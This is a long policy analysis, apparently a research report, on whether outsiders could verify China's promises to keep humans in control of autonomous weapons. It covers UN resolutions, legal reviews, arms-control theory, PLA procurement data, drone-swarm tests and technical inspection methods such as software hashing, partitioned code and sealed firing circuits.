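The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In December 2025 it adopted one by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. China abstained, and Russia and the United States voted against, according to Bruun and colleagues. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. In 2026 almost the same number of states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

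China's abstention on the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is weak evidence of its attitude to inspection. The resolution asked CCW members to finish the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". China may have disliked the reference to negotiations, given its view that states must first agree on definitions. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and China did not vote against it or abstain. That resolution arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva.

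### What a legal weapons review can show

The expert group's text relies heavily on legal reviews, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires China and the protocol's other parties to conduct. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded the group of this obligation in March, when the draft still said that states "should" conduct reviews.

A good legal review can stop a flawed weapon before it hurts anyone. If tests show that a drone's software often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, the reviewing lawyers can reject the drone or restrict it to areas without civilians. They also see test results that no outsider would get.

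But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and Article 36 doesn't require the government to publish their conclusions or show them to another state. An update can also change how an AI weapon behaves. Under the December draft, a state should review a modification if it has a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets, but the state itself would judge what is significant.

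A review might not even cover whether a human is in control, because it assesses whether the weapon's use would be lawful, and states disagree on whether the law requires human control. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believe humanitarian law implicitly requires it, while the United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement. Reviewers who took the American view could approve a drone that attacks without an operator's consent, as long as it distinguished soldiers from civilians well enough. A complete set of Chinese reviews would therefore not necessarily show whether China's weapons were under human control.

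China reveals so little about its own reviews that outsiders cannot tell whether they are rigorous, superficial or nonexistent. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako calls checking any major power's compliance under these conditions "largely tilting at windmills".

Governments do compare their methods of legal review. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third in a series of expert meetings on the subject, which the Australian government convened in Geneva. Meetings like this can improve reviews and show which questions a competent review should cover. If China described its procedure at one of them, other governments would learn who conducts its reviews and at what stage, but they still could not check the result for any particular weapon.

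### Investigators who arrive after an attack

Mako names the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court as sources of limited outside oversight. All three deal mainly with what happens in wars.

The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC the right to visit prisoners of war, and it raises suspected violations with governments, usually in confidence. Its delegates might hear from survivors that a drone had attacked a clinic, but they have no right to examine the drone's software. They rarely publish what they learn, because governments would stop letting them in.

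UN bodies such as the Human Rights Council can set up a fact-finding mission without the consent of the state under investigation, but that state can refuse to let it in. Myanmar did so after 2017, and the mission worked from satellite images and interviews with refugees. Such evidence can show that a village burned, and often who burned it, but it would seldom show whether an officer or a computer chose the target.

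The International Criminal Court tries individuals and does not certify weapons. China, Russia and the United States are not members. The court can still prosecute their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory, but any of the three could veto a referral from the UN Security Council. Prosecutors would also have to prove a war crime, and deploying a weapon that nobody controls is not in itself a crime under the court's statute.

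Investigators also have no recent battlefields to examine in China's case, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. If China broke its promise in peacetime by deploying drones that attack without human control, none of these bodies would have reason to look until people had died.

### Enough monitoring, but not too much

A new inspectorate could fill these gaps, but governments usually don't want one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the security risks of monitoring. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each needs to be sure that the other is complying. The monitoring that would provide this assurance also exposes a state's military weaknesses, and a rival that learns about them might attack or make harsher demands. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much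 to be safe.

Their formal model is more elaborate, but two inequalities capture the idea. Suppose that China has promised not to deploy drones that attack without an operator's approval, and that foreign inspectors visit its drone units *m* times a year. Let *p(m)* be the probability that they catch a violation, *G* what China would gain by cheating undetected, and *L* what it would lose if caught. The visits deter cheating if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

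*p(m)* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p(m)*) × *G*

The visits also harm China's security by revealing things about its forces. Let *c(m)* be that harm and *V* the value of the agreement to China, for instance because its rivals accept the same limits. China will admit the inspectors only if the harm is no greater than the value:

*c(m)* ≤ *V*

An agreement is possible only if some number of visits satisfies both inequalities.

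In an example with invented numbers, China would gain 30 points from cheating undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it, and the agreement is worth 32 points to it. Each visit adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection and does China 4 points of harm. With five visits, the expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × 20 = 10 and the expected gain is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so China would still benefit from cheating. With six, both are 12, which is just enough to deter it. China can tolerate up to eight visits, because eight do 32 points of harm, which equals the value of the agreement. The two sides could therefore settle on six, seven or eight visits.

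Small changes can close that gap or open it again:

| Situation | Chance of detection added per visit | Harm per visit | Fewest visits that deter cheating | Most visits China would accept | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 points | 4 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Inspectors have to read the targeting software | 10 points | 8 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Violations are easy to hide in software | 5 points | 4 | 12 | 8 | No |
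| Inspectors read the software through a tool that hides most of it | 10 points | 5 | 6 | 6 | Yes, just |

If the inspections were mutual, the Pentagon would also have to accept Chinese inspectors on terms that were safe for American forces, which could be just as difficult.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq shows most clearly how inspections can threaten the security of the inspected state. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the early 1990s, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because he feared what they would reveal about his defences and his own security. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security services. His obstruction led many governments to believe he was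 still hiding weapons.

Military AI seems to fit the theory well. If China let inspectors watch the drone abort its attack when it loses its radio link, it would show that it keeps its promise, but it would also show them that they could defeat the drone by jamming the link. Similarly, someone who studied a targeting program closely could learn which camouflage would fool it. Drones of one type normally run the same software, so they would all share any weakness an inspector found. Counting missiles, by contrast, doesn't show an inspector how to stop them.

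The national security clause in the December draft and Türkiye's refusal to share source code and training data also suggest that states fear exposure. They are only modest evidence, because the Geneva talks never got far enough to test whether states would accept inspectors. Delegations were still arguing about whether to negotiate rules at all. Governments that don't want a rule have no need to worry about who would enforce it, so the lack of verification may come as much from disagreement over the rules as from fear of exposure.

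The theory also allows for checks that reveal little. An inspector who looked at training records, or confirmed that each drone unit had a named responsible officer, would learn almost nothing about how to defeat the drones. China could safely allow many such visits, but each would add little to the chance of catching the violation that other governments worry about most, a weapon that attacks without anyone's approval.

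### When the forbidden version looks like the permitted one

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to control some of them. They argue that two properties of a technology make the difference by affecting this trade-off. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If it is everywhere, inspectors will come across many unrelated secrets. In terms of the inequalities, poor distinguishability raises the number of visits that deterrence requires, and deep integration raises the harm each visit does. Arms control is least likely where a technology is both hard to distinguish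 and deeply integrated.

Widespread civilian use does not on its own make a technology impossible to inspect. Many civilian industries use chemicals, yet members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors into commercial plants. A laboratory can tell a nerve agent from a pesticide, so inspectors can get a clear answer from a sample without learning everything about the factory.

The same kinds of chips and image-recognition software can be used in a delivery drone or a weapon, and armed forces use AI in logistics, maintenance and intelligence as well as in targeting. A general ban on military AI would therefore be close to impossible to verify, because inspectors would need access to almost everything a modern military does.

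China's promises are narrower than that. To check that a person controls a weapon, an inspector has to distinguish a drone that waits for an operator's approval from an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting that a technician could change after the visit. Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning still holds, but the uses that are hard to tell apart are both military, rather than one military and one civilian.

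Integration makes some promises harder to verify than others. Drones and their software are spread across many units and suppliers, some of which also sell to civilians. Nuclear command and control is more self-contained, with dedicated equipment and relatively few people who can authorise a launch. Vaynman and Volpe's argument implies that this should make it easier to inspect, but its secrets are also the most dangerous to reveal. An enemy that understood how China transmits a launch order might believe it could block one, so the harm from a single inspection could outweigh the benefits of the whole agreement.

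Neither theory makes verification impossible in principle, because inspectors can sometimes learn one fact without learning the rest. The covers over START I warheads worked this way. For a drone, an equivalent method would confirm that it needs an operator's approval without revealing what the targeting software recognises or how to jam the radio link.

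## What can outsiders find out without China's cooperation?

Inspectors would need China's permission, but without it analysts abroad can still read what the PLA asks companies to build, study what its officers write about AI, and watch the weapons tests that state television broadcasts. Foreign governments can also use satellite images and intercepted signals. Most of this material is evidence of what the PLA can do or wants to do, not of whether it keeps its promises.

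A new system usually begins as a request to suppliers and then becomes a prototype. It reaches ordinary units only if the prototype works and the military buys more. In China, outsiders can see many of the requests, some of the prototypes and very little of what units have in service.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Two studies from Georgetown's CSET cover the buying stage. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of procurement documents and translate them, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese.

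The PLA wanted software to find, identify and track targets on land, at sea and in space, and to predict political events from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and others were for technology to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter. The team links the PLA's interest in decision-support systems partly to its low confidence in its officers' decisions. An officer whose judgement the army doubts may find it hard to overrule the software, which would weaken human control.

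A request that required an operator to confirm every target would be useful evidence about China's promises. But the examples in the study mostly describe what software should detect, fuse or predict, not who approves an attack. The team found no requests for major weapons systems and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. Classified purchases are missing. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so many were probably experiments. The team also couldn't tell whether any of them led to a working system that the PLA adopted.

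McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at contracts. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 different winners. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 each, in a country whose military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. Between May and December 2023 the PLA published 1,039 of these notices, and in the same months of 2024 it published 1,249. (The study gives the increase as 16%, but its own counts work out at 20%.)

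A contract award is firmer evidence than a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered anything useful. The winners also illustrate Vaynman and Volpe's point about integration. Of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and many of these advertise products for both civilian and military customers. An outsider would have to watch hundreds of ordinary technology firms to follow the PLA's AI from factory to unit.

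### What the Pentagon and Chinese officers describe

The Department of Defense's latest annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, appeared in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. The department judged that the PLA was still experimenting with AI and working out its doctrine for "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI is used throughout the force. China was investing in AI for uncrewed vehicles, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns.

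The department reported more than experiments for at least one relevant technology, writing that the PLA was "investing in and fielding" automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. Such a system can find a ship, but a person or another system has to decide whether to attack it.

The Pentagon can use classified intelligence, so its judgements deserve more weight than those based only on public documents. However, its report's technology chapter gives no sources, and readers cannot check how it separated experiments from equipment in service. The Pentagon is also the PLA's main rival, and a capable PLA helps it argue for funding.

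The department also summarises Chinese military writing about command. Since 2021, PLA writers have discussed "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network gathers data from every service and AI analyses it quickly, so that commanders can find and attack weak points in American forces. PLA planners also want war games that show commanders the likely results of different plans, so they can adjust them. Commanders still make choices in both descriptions, but these describe how the PLA hopes to fight, and an officer with ten seconds to accept a computer's proposal is in a very different position from one with an hour. China's military strategic guidelines, the top document in its military planning, are not public.

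Research by military scientists is even further from equipment in service, because training a system in a laboratory is at most the start of a prototype. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers had used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

### One soldier and 200 drones

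On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the PLA said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, and that the drones could fly in formation and divide tasks among themselves. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that they were fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles at once. Chinese engineers had already flown 200 fixed-wing drones together by 2017.

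The footage does not establish what the soldier controlled. If he spent ten seconds examining and approving each of 200 targets, he would need more than half an hour, probably too long in a battle. He might instead approve a whole group of targets at once, or set the task and then only watch. DroneXL argues that "controlling" so many drones usually means supervising them as a mission commander. Many of the drones might also only scout and never attack.

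The drones can also keep cooperating after they lose contact with their operator, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. That would be hard to reconcile with China's call for weapons that people can suspend at any time, unless the drones cooperate only to fly home safely. To judge whether the swarm would meet China's standard, an analyst would need to know whether it is allowed to attack after losing contact.

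CCTV showed a different system, Atlas, on 25 March. One Atlas vehicle can launch 48 drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96, according to the EurAsian Times (2026). At that rate a swarm of 200 would need three command vehicles, so either the January test used a different system or "control" meant something different there. In the March footage, Atlas reportedly picked out and struck a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*.

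The test broadcast by CCTV is evidence that the software can recognise a particular kind of target, at least on a prepared range. Viewers could not tell whether someone off camera confirmed the choice of target, or how many earlier attempts had failed. The launch vehicle had already appeared at a Chinese air show in 2024, so the hardware is real. But outsiders cannot learn from an air show or a filmed test how many units have the vehicle, or what rules their crews follow.

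### How much has China closed off?

China chose to publish the procurement notices and broadcast the tests, so neither counts as independent evidence. China can also take material away, and in 2022 and 2023 it restricted several of the databases that foreign researchers relied on:

- **Company records.** Wind Information, China's biggest financial data provider, told some customers in late 2022 that it was limiting what users abroad could see because of new rules from the cybersecurity regulator, according to Zhu and Xie (2023), in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*. Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023) adds that Wind had stopped clients outside the mainland from using its company registry, while other services continued.
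- **Academic work.** From 1 April 2023 the portal CNKI cut foreign universities off from dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications that appear in China.
- **Procurement documents and patents.** The authorities restricted or cut off overseas access to databases of both, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in beSpacific's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box*.

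The official explanation for the CNKI cuts was a security review. According to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, the regulator said that the portal contained personal information and sensitive material about scientific achievements, and it described the suspension as temporary. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Fox News, reported that the wider restrictions were partly a response to American think tanks studying how China's military uses civilian technology, a subject that CSET studies.

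The restrictions made research harder without stopping it. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, researchers said they had been able to continue, and CSET collected thousands of PLA notices that appeared after the restrictions began. The PLA has a reason to keep publishing notices, since it uses them to reach companies that have never worked for it. But it can block foreign readers, or delete a notice once bidding closes. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online", but don't explain why. They also left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to get in touch. Another team would therefore struggle to check their findings independently.

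The press accounts describe the position in 2023. Access to particular databases may have widened or narrowed since then.

### Satellites and intercepted signals

Foreign governments can collect some evidence even if China publishes nothing. Satellites are most useful for distinguishing prototypes from equipment in service. If images showed dozens of Atlas launch vehicles parked at ordinary army bases, analysts could be fairly sure that the PLA had moved past testing. Images of a test range might also show how many drones took part in a test and what they hit.

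Satellite images would not show whether a person or a machine picked a weapon's targets. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) contrasts autonomous weapons with uranium enrichment, which requires large and distinctive equipment. Autonomy lies mainly in software, which satellite images cannot capture.

Kallenborn suggests that a state might use signals intelligence to intercept orders or discussions about using weapons autonomously. An intercepted order to switch a drone unit to autonomous mode would be better evidence than any satellite image. But armies encrypt such messages, and a unit might receive the order on paper or over a buried cable.

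Radio traffic between a drone and its operator is easier to detect than to interpret. A burst of signals just before an attack could be an operator's approval, or it could be the drone sending back video. Silence might mean that nobody approved the attack, that an officer chose the target before launch, or that the drone received its commands through a fibre-optic cable, as many drones in Ukraine do. Jamming offers a better test. If drones keep finding and striking moving targets while the enemy jams every radio link, remote control is unlikely unless they use cables.

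A government that gathers intelligence on China's compliance may not want to share it. If Washington published an intercepted Chinese order, Beijing would learn which of its communications were insecure. Without publication, the intercept would help the United States verify China's promise, but most other governments would hear an accusation without seeing the proof. China can also gather intelligence on American forces. By January 2024 it had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites, over three times as many as in 2018, according to the Department of Defense.

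### Checking after an attack

Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, thinks arms control usually looks for weapons at the wrong stage. Inspectors can search for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons during production because these need special materials, equipment and skills. A simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. He proposes examining weapons during or after combat and punishing states that broke the rules. He doesn't expect this to stop every violation, but thinks it could deter the worst.

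Reaction speed is one clue that a weapon acted autonomously. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because computers react faster than people. If sensors recorded a drone attacking a vehicle a tenth of a second after it came into view, a remote operator could hardly have seen the vehicle, made a decision and sent a command. A slow reaction would be much weaker evidence of human control, because a programmer could add a delay.

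The number of drones is another clue. One person cannot steer hundreds of them, so a large swarm probably coordinates itself. Kallenborn acknowledges that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look similar from a distance, and suggests watching whether the swarm adapts to unexpected events. But even a swarm that steers itself around an obstacle may wait for human permission to attack.

Investigators can learn more from captured drones. They can recover flight logs, images and video, although a log's reliability depends on how well it was protected against tampering. They can also trace components, as the organisation Conflict Armament Research does, and take the hardware and software apart to see how they work. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously if it has no means of receiving commands. Investigators would still have to rule out the possibility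 that it flew to coordinates a person had chosen, for instance by checking whether it carried a sensor and software for finding targets.

He also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, and the presence of one as inconclusive. The first inference is too strong as a general rule. Israel's Harpy hunted radars on its own long before such chips existed, because homing in on a radar signal takes little computing power. The inference makes more sense for a drone that has to recognise tanks or people on camera.

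Kallenborn notes that investigators often have reference data for commercial drones, whose parts and software are known, but not for military ones. Advanced military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves before anyone can examine them. He regards forensics as a source of clues to combine with other information.

China presents a more basic difficulty because the PLA has not used its newest systems in a war, so investigators have no wreckage to collect. Ukraine and Russia, by contrast, have both fielded more than a million drones, and investigators can collect what is left of them. Investigators could study a Chinese drone that another country had bought and lost in combat, but the manufacturer may have given the buyer different software, and the buyer's officers would have decided how to use it. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the PLA from forensics unless it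 goes to war or one of its drones crashes somewhere accessible.

### How much is one clue worth?

A clue can be useful and still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts see a 30% chance that a new Chinese drone system attacks without anyone's approval. They then learn that its drones keep manoeuvring together after losing their radio link. If 80% of systems that attack without approval do this, but so do 20% of remotely operated ones, the analysts' estimate should rise to about 63%.

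Out of 100 such systems, 30 would attack without approval, and 24 of those would show the behaviour. The other 70 would be remotely operated, and 14 of those would show it too. The behaviour would therefore appear in 38 systems, of which 24 attack without approval:

*0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%*

The analysts' estimate of the probability of a violation has risen from 30% to about 63%. That might justify asking China for an explanation, but if they accused every country whose system showed this behaviour, more than a third of the accusations would be false.

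A second clue of the same strength would raise the figure to 87%, but only if it were independent of the first, and clues about drones often aren't. The same software may keep a swarm together without a radio link and let one soldier direct 200 drones, so seeing both abilities adds less evidence than two independent clues would. A single clue could bring the analysts to 95% only if it turned up in fewer than 2% of remotely operated systems. A missing receiver might be that rare, but someone would need to physically examine the drone to notice it.

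Outside observation of the PLA can support fairly confident judgements about what Chinese systems can do, but seldom about whether a human made the decision to attack. Investigators have already faced this limit in Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. The dispute was therefore mainly about the human role in the attack.

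## Can inspectors tell from a weapon whether it is autonomous?

Even if China let foreign inspectors take apart one of its armed drones, they could identify every chip and trace every wire without learning whether the drone waits for an operator's approval before it attacks. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that the same aircraft can operate with or without that approval, and only the control software differs. The two versions of the software may differ by a single setting.

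Software is also easy to replace. Once the inspectors had left, technicians could install a different program on every drone at the base. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that this is far easier than building more missiles or enrichment plants. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

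### Two missiles that looked alike

Negotiators of the INF Treaty solved a problem that seems similar. The Americans worried that a sealed canister on a launcher for the permitted SS-25 might hide a banned SS-20. The SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each type and took benchmark readings, which its Soviet escorts confirmed. Later teams measured only the outside of the canisters. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings.

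The measurement worked because the neutrons came from the warheads, and the missiles could be told apart by how many warheads they carried. Both sides recorded the data, so neither had to trust the other's figures. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, the neutron measurement was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components.

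Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American government laboratory, use the same case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to contrast nuclear verification with AI verification. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

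A drone might use a neural network to recognise a tank, but ordinary software around the network usually controls whether the attack has to wait for an operator's approval. If the owner let inspectors read that software, they could check it without understanding how the network recognises tanks.

### The American commission's verdict

In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It saw no feasible technical way for states to show each other whether a weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and NSCAI expected states to refuse because this would endanger the security of their systems.

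The second half of this argument is about secrecy. It implies that inspectors could learn something useful from the code but that no state would let them see it. NSCAI also had other reasons to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, including its belief that Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be empty. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used alleged problems with verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control. But NSCAI urged the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways of showing that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details, so it did not regard the problem as permanent.

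A month earlier, in *AI Verification* (2021), a report for CSET, Matthew Mittelsteadt had proposed ways inspectors might do this. He thought few practical proposals existed at the time. He concentrated on machines such as military drones, and called his proposals possibilities for engineers to work on, not answers.

### Counting and examining hardware

The simplest check is to count the drones, measure them and look inside. Getting inspectors to the equipment is not technically difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says states could physically inspect data centres and chip factories now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, though it predicts that political will and privacy will be large barriers.

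Counting a state's drones doesn't show how many are autonomous. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the counting rules of past treaties therefore don't suit autonomous weapons. Almost any weapon could have autonomous functions, and the parts of an autonomous weapon can be in several places. For example, a computer in a vehicle can choose targets for drones many miles away.

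Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors look for AI chips. If the part of a weapon that controls firing has no AI chip and no connection to a part that has one, AI probably does not control it. Checking for chips reveals less than reading software, because a quick look at a chip does not expose its design. He recommends it only as a first pass, to decide which systems need closer examination.

A search for AI chips may miss small drones, because an ordinary processor can be enough to run their AI. Chips have also changed since 2021, and phone processors now commonly include circuits for AI. Inspectors might therefore find such circuits in a drone that uses them only to steady its video. A chip search works better for large vehicles that need fast processing, but even there it shows only that the machine could run AI.

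### Reading only part of the code

Inspectors may need to see only part of a drone's software. Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. In an armed drone, the part that releases the weapon would be open to inspection, while fuel management, navigation and target recognition could stay secret. This is a software version of managed access, the rules that let a host protect unrelated secrets.

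Inspectors would assume that every closed zone contains AI, then trace where the open zone gets its instructions. The drone would pass only if every command to fire had to come from an open zone with a human at the other end.

The zones need a boundary that inspectors can understand. Mittelsteadt suggests a "checkpoint", a short program through which every instruction to the weapon has to pass. It could let the targeting AI send coordinates but not orders to fire. Inspectors would then need to understand only this program instead of the whole drone. Checking it would prove that no AI on board can fire by itself while the program is installed, and would reveal little to a rival about how the drone finds targets.

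Most current weapons are not built this way. Their parts are closely connected, so redesigning them would take engineers many years, and the checkpoint might slow the weapons down. Opening part of the code would also make it easier to hack. Mittelsteadt expects designers to keep their secrets out of the open zones, which protects the secrets but also gives designers a reason to make those zones as small as possible.

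Two further difficulties complicate inspections of the drones that worry other governments most. A loitering munition is itself the weapon and attacks by steering into the target, so the code that inspectors need to see is mixed up with the navigation code. The order to attack also arrives by radio. Inspectors who examine only the drone can establish that the order comes from outside, but they would also have to inspect the control station to learn whether a person or a computer sent it.

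### Checking that the software is still the same

Once inspectors have approved a version of the software, they can record its hash, a short code computed from the file. Mittelsteadt put the 39,808-word Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters. Changing one letter of Genesis, or one setting in a drone, would produce a completely different hash. On the next visit, inspectors would compute the hash again and compare it with the one on file.

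A matching hash proves, without revealing the code, that the software is the version on record, but not that this version keeps a human in control. If China declared a hash and nobody examined the software behind it, inspectors could confirm only that the drones all ran the same unknown program.

The comparison is also reliable only if inspectors can trust the device that computes the hash. If the drone's own computer does it, a dishonest owner could keep a copy of the approved software in memory and have the drone hash that copy while it runs something else. Inspectors would need to read the memory with their own equipment, or rely on a tamper-resistant chip that both sides trust. The hash would also have to cover every settings file and neural network, since the same program can behave differently when these change.

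Random sampling does not solve the timing problem. If a tenth of the drones at a large base ran forbidden software, inspectors who tested 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But the INF Treaty gave host countries nine hours to bring inspectors to a site, and technicians could reinstall the approved software on many drones in that time. The chance of finding a violation would then fall to almost nothing.

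Mittelsteadt therefore considers two ways to monitor the software between visits. A device could periodically hash a drone's code and transmit the result, or a sensor could measure the electromagnetic radiation that every processor gives off. The sensor would learn the normal pattern of the approved software and report anything unfamiliar, without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, a Pentagon agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time.

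That figure is encouraging, but the researchers were looking for intruders' software, not for changes by an owner with months to imitate the approved pattern. Mittelsteadt adds that ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers can alter the signal. Even if only 1% of sensors gave a false alarm each day, a fleet of 1,000 drones would produce ten a day.

Legitimate updates would also set off the alarm. CNAS warns that if a state improved its software just before a conflict, its rivals might take the alarm as a sign of cheating. The alternative is to fix the critical code permanently in a chip, so that nobody can alter it without replacing the chip. The army could not then correct a fault in that code with an update, and inspectors would still have to check that the original chip was in place.

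Armies would also have to agree on a hash function and be ready to replace it. Mittelsteadt thought in 2021 that forging a matching hash was extremely unlikely with the best functions, but he advised governments to prepare for weaknesses.

### Watching the weapon in trials

Inspectors could test what the weapon does without examining its code. They might launch a drone over a range with several old tanks, have the operator withhold approval, and see whether it attacks. They could then jam its radio and check that the drone aborts. CNAS similarly suggests that states could write rules about behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, and let each navy decide how to program its ships.

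A trial shows how this drone behaved with this software under these conditions. If a faulty drone attacked without approval in 5% of flights, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no violation in 59 independent flights:

*0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05*

So 59 clean flights would be fairly good evidence that any fault occurs less often than that, but poor evidence against deliberate cheating. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. A drone could similarly require approval only when its satellite position places it on the test range. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the drone, the place and the time themselves, but they could not reproduce wartime conditions.

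Trials also expose a drone's weaknesses to camouflage and jamming. The host could limit what observers see by using simple targets and a prearranged jamming signal, but each limit would make cheating easier.

### A firing circuit that needs a human signal

The strongest check on hardware would be to build the weapon so that its software cannot fire it alone. Mittelsteadt describes the basic form, an "air gap," in which no wire or other link connects the AI to the weapon, so the AI cannot use it. Most drones need some connection between the two, so a more practical design would put a small sealed circuit between the onboard computer and the detonator. The circuit would arm the warhead only when it received a one-time code from the operator's console, and the onboard computer would not hold the code.

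Inspectors could examine the circuit, X-ray a random sample of drones and test whether any of them armed without a code. Changing the targeting software would not remove the restriction, because it is in the hardware. Inspectors would learn nothing about how the drone recognises targets, although they might learn something about the radio link.

Permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without authorisation, are a partial precedent. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. NSCAI was not sure that AI had an equivalent that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also making the weapon much more effective. A simple firing circuit might qualify, because it would not help a drone find or hit anything.

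An owner could still get around the circuit. A technician could bypass it with a piece of wire, and inspectors would discover this only if they came back and found a broken seal. A computer at the control station could send the codes automatically. An operator might also send a code before launch and let the drone choose its own target an hour later. To prevent the last of these, the rules could make each code expire within seconds, so that someone had to send it after the drone had found a target. But then an enemy could disarm the drone by jamming its radio, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones.

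### Proving which model produced an output

Since 2021, cryptographers have made progress on a different problem: proving that a specific AI model produced a given output. The model's owner first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, much like a hash, and can then compute a proof for each output. Others can check the proof without seeing the model's internal values, and a forged proof would almost certainly fail.

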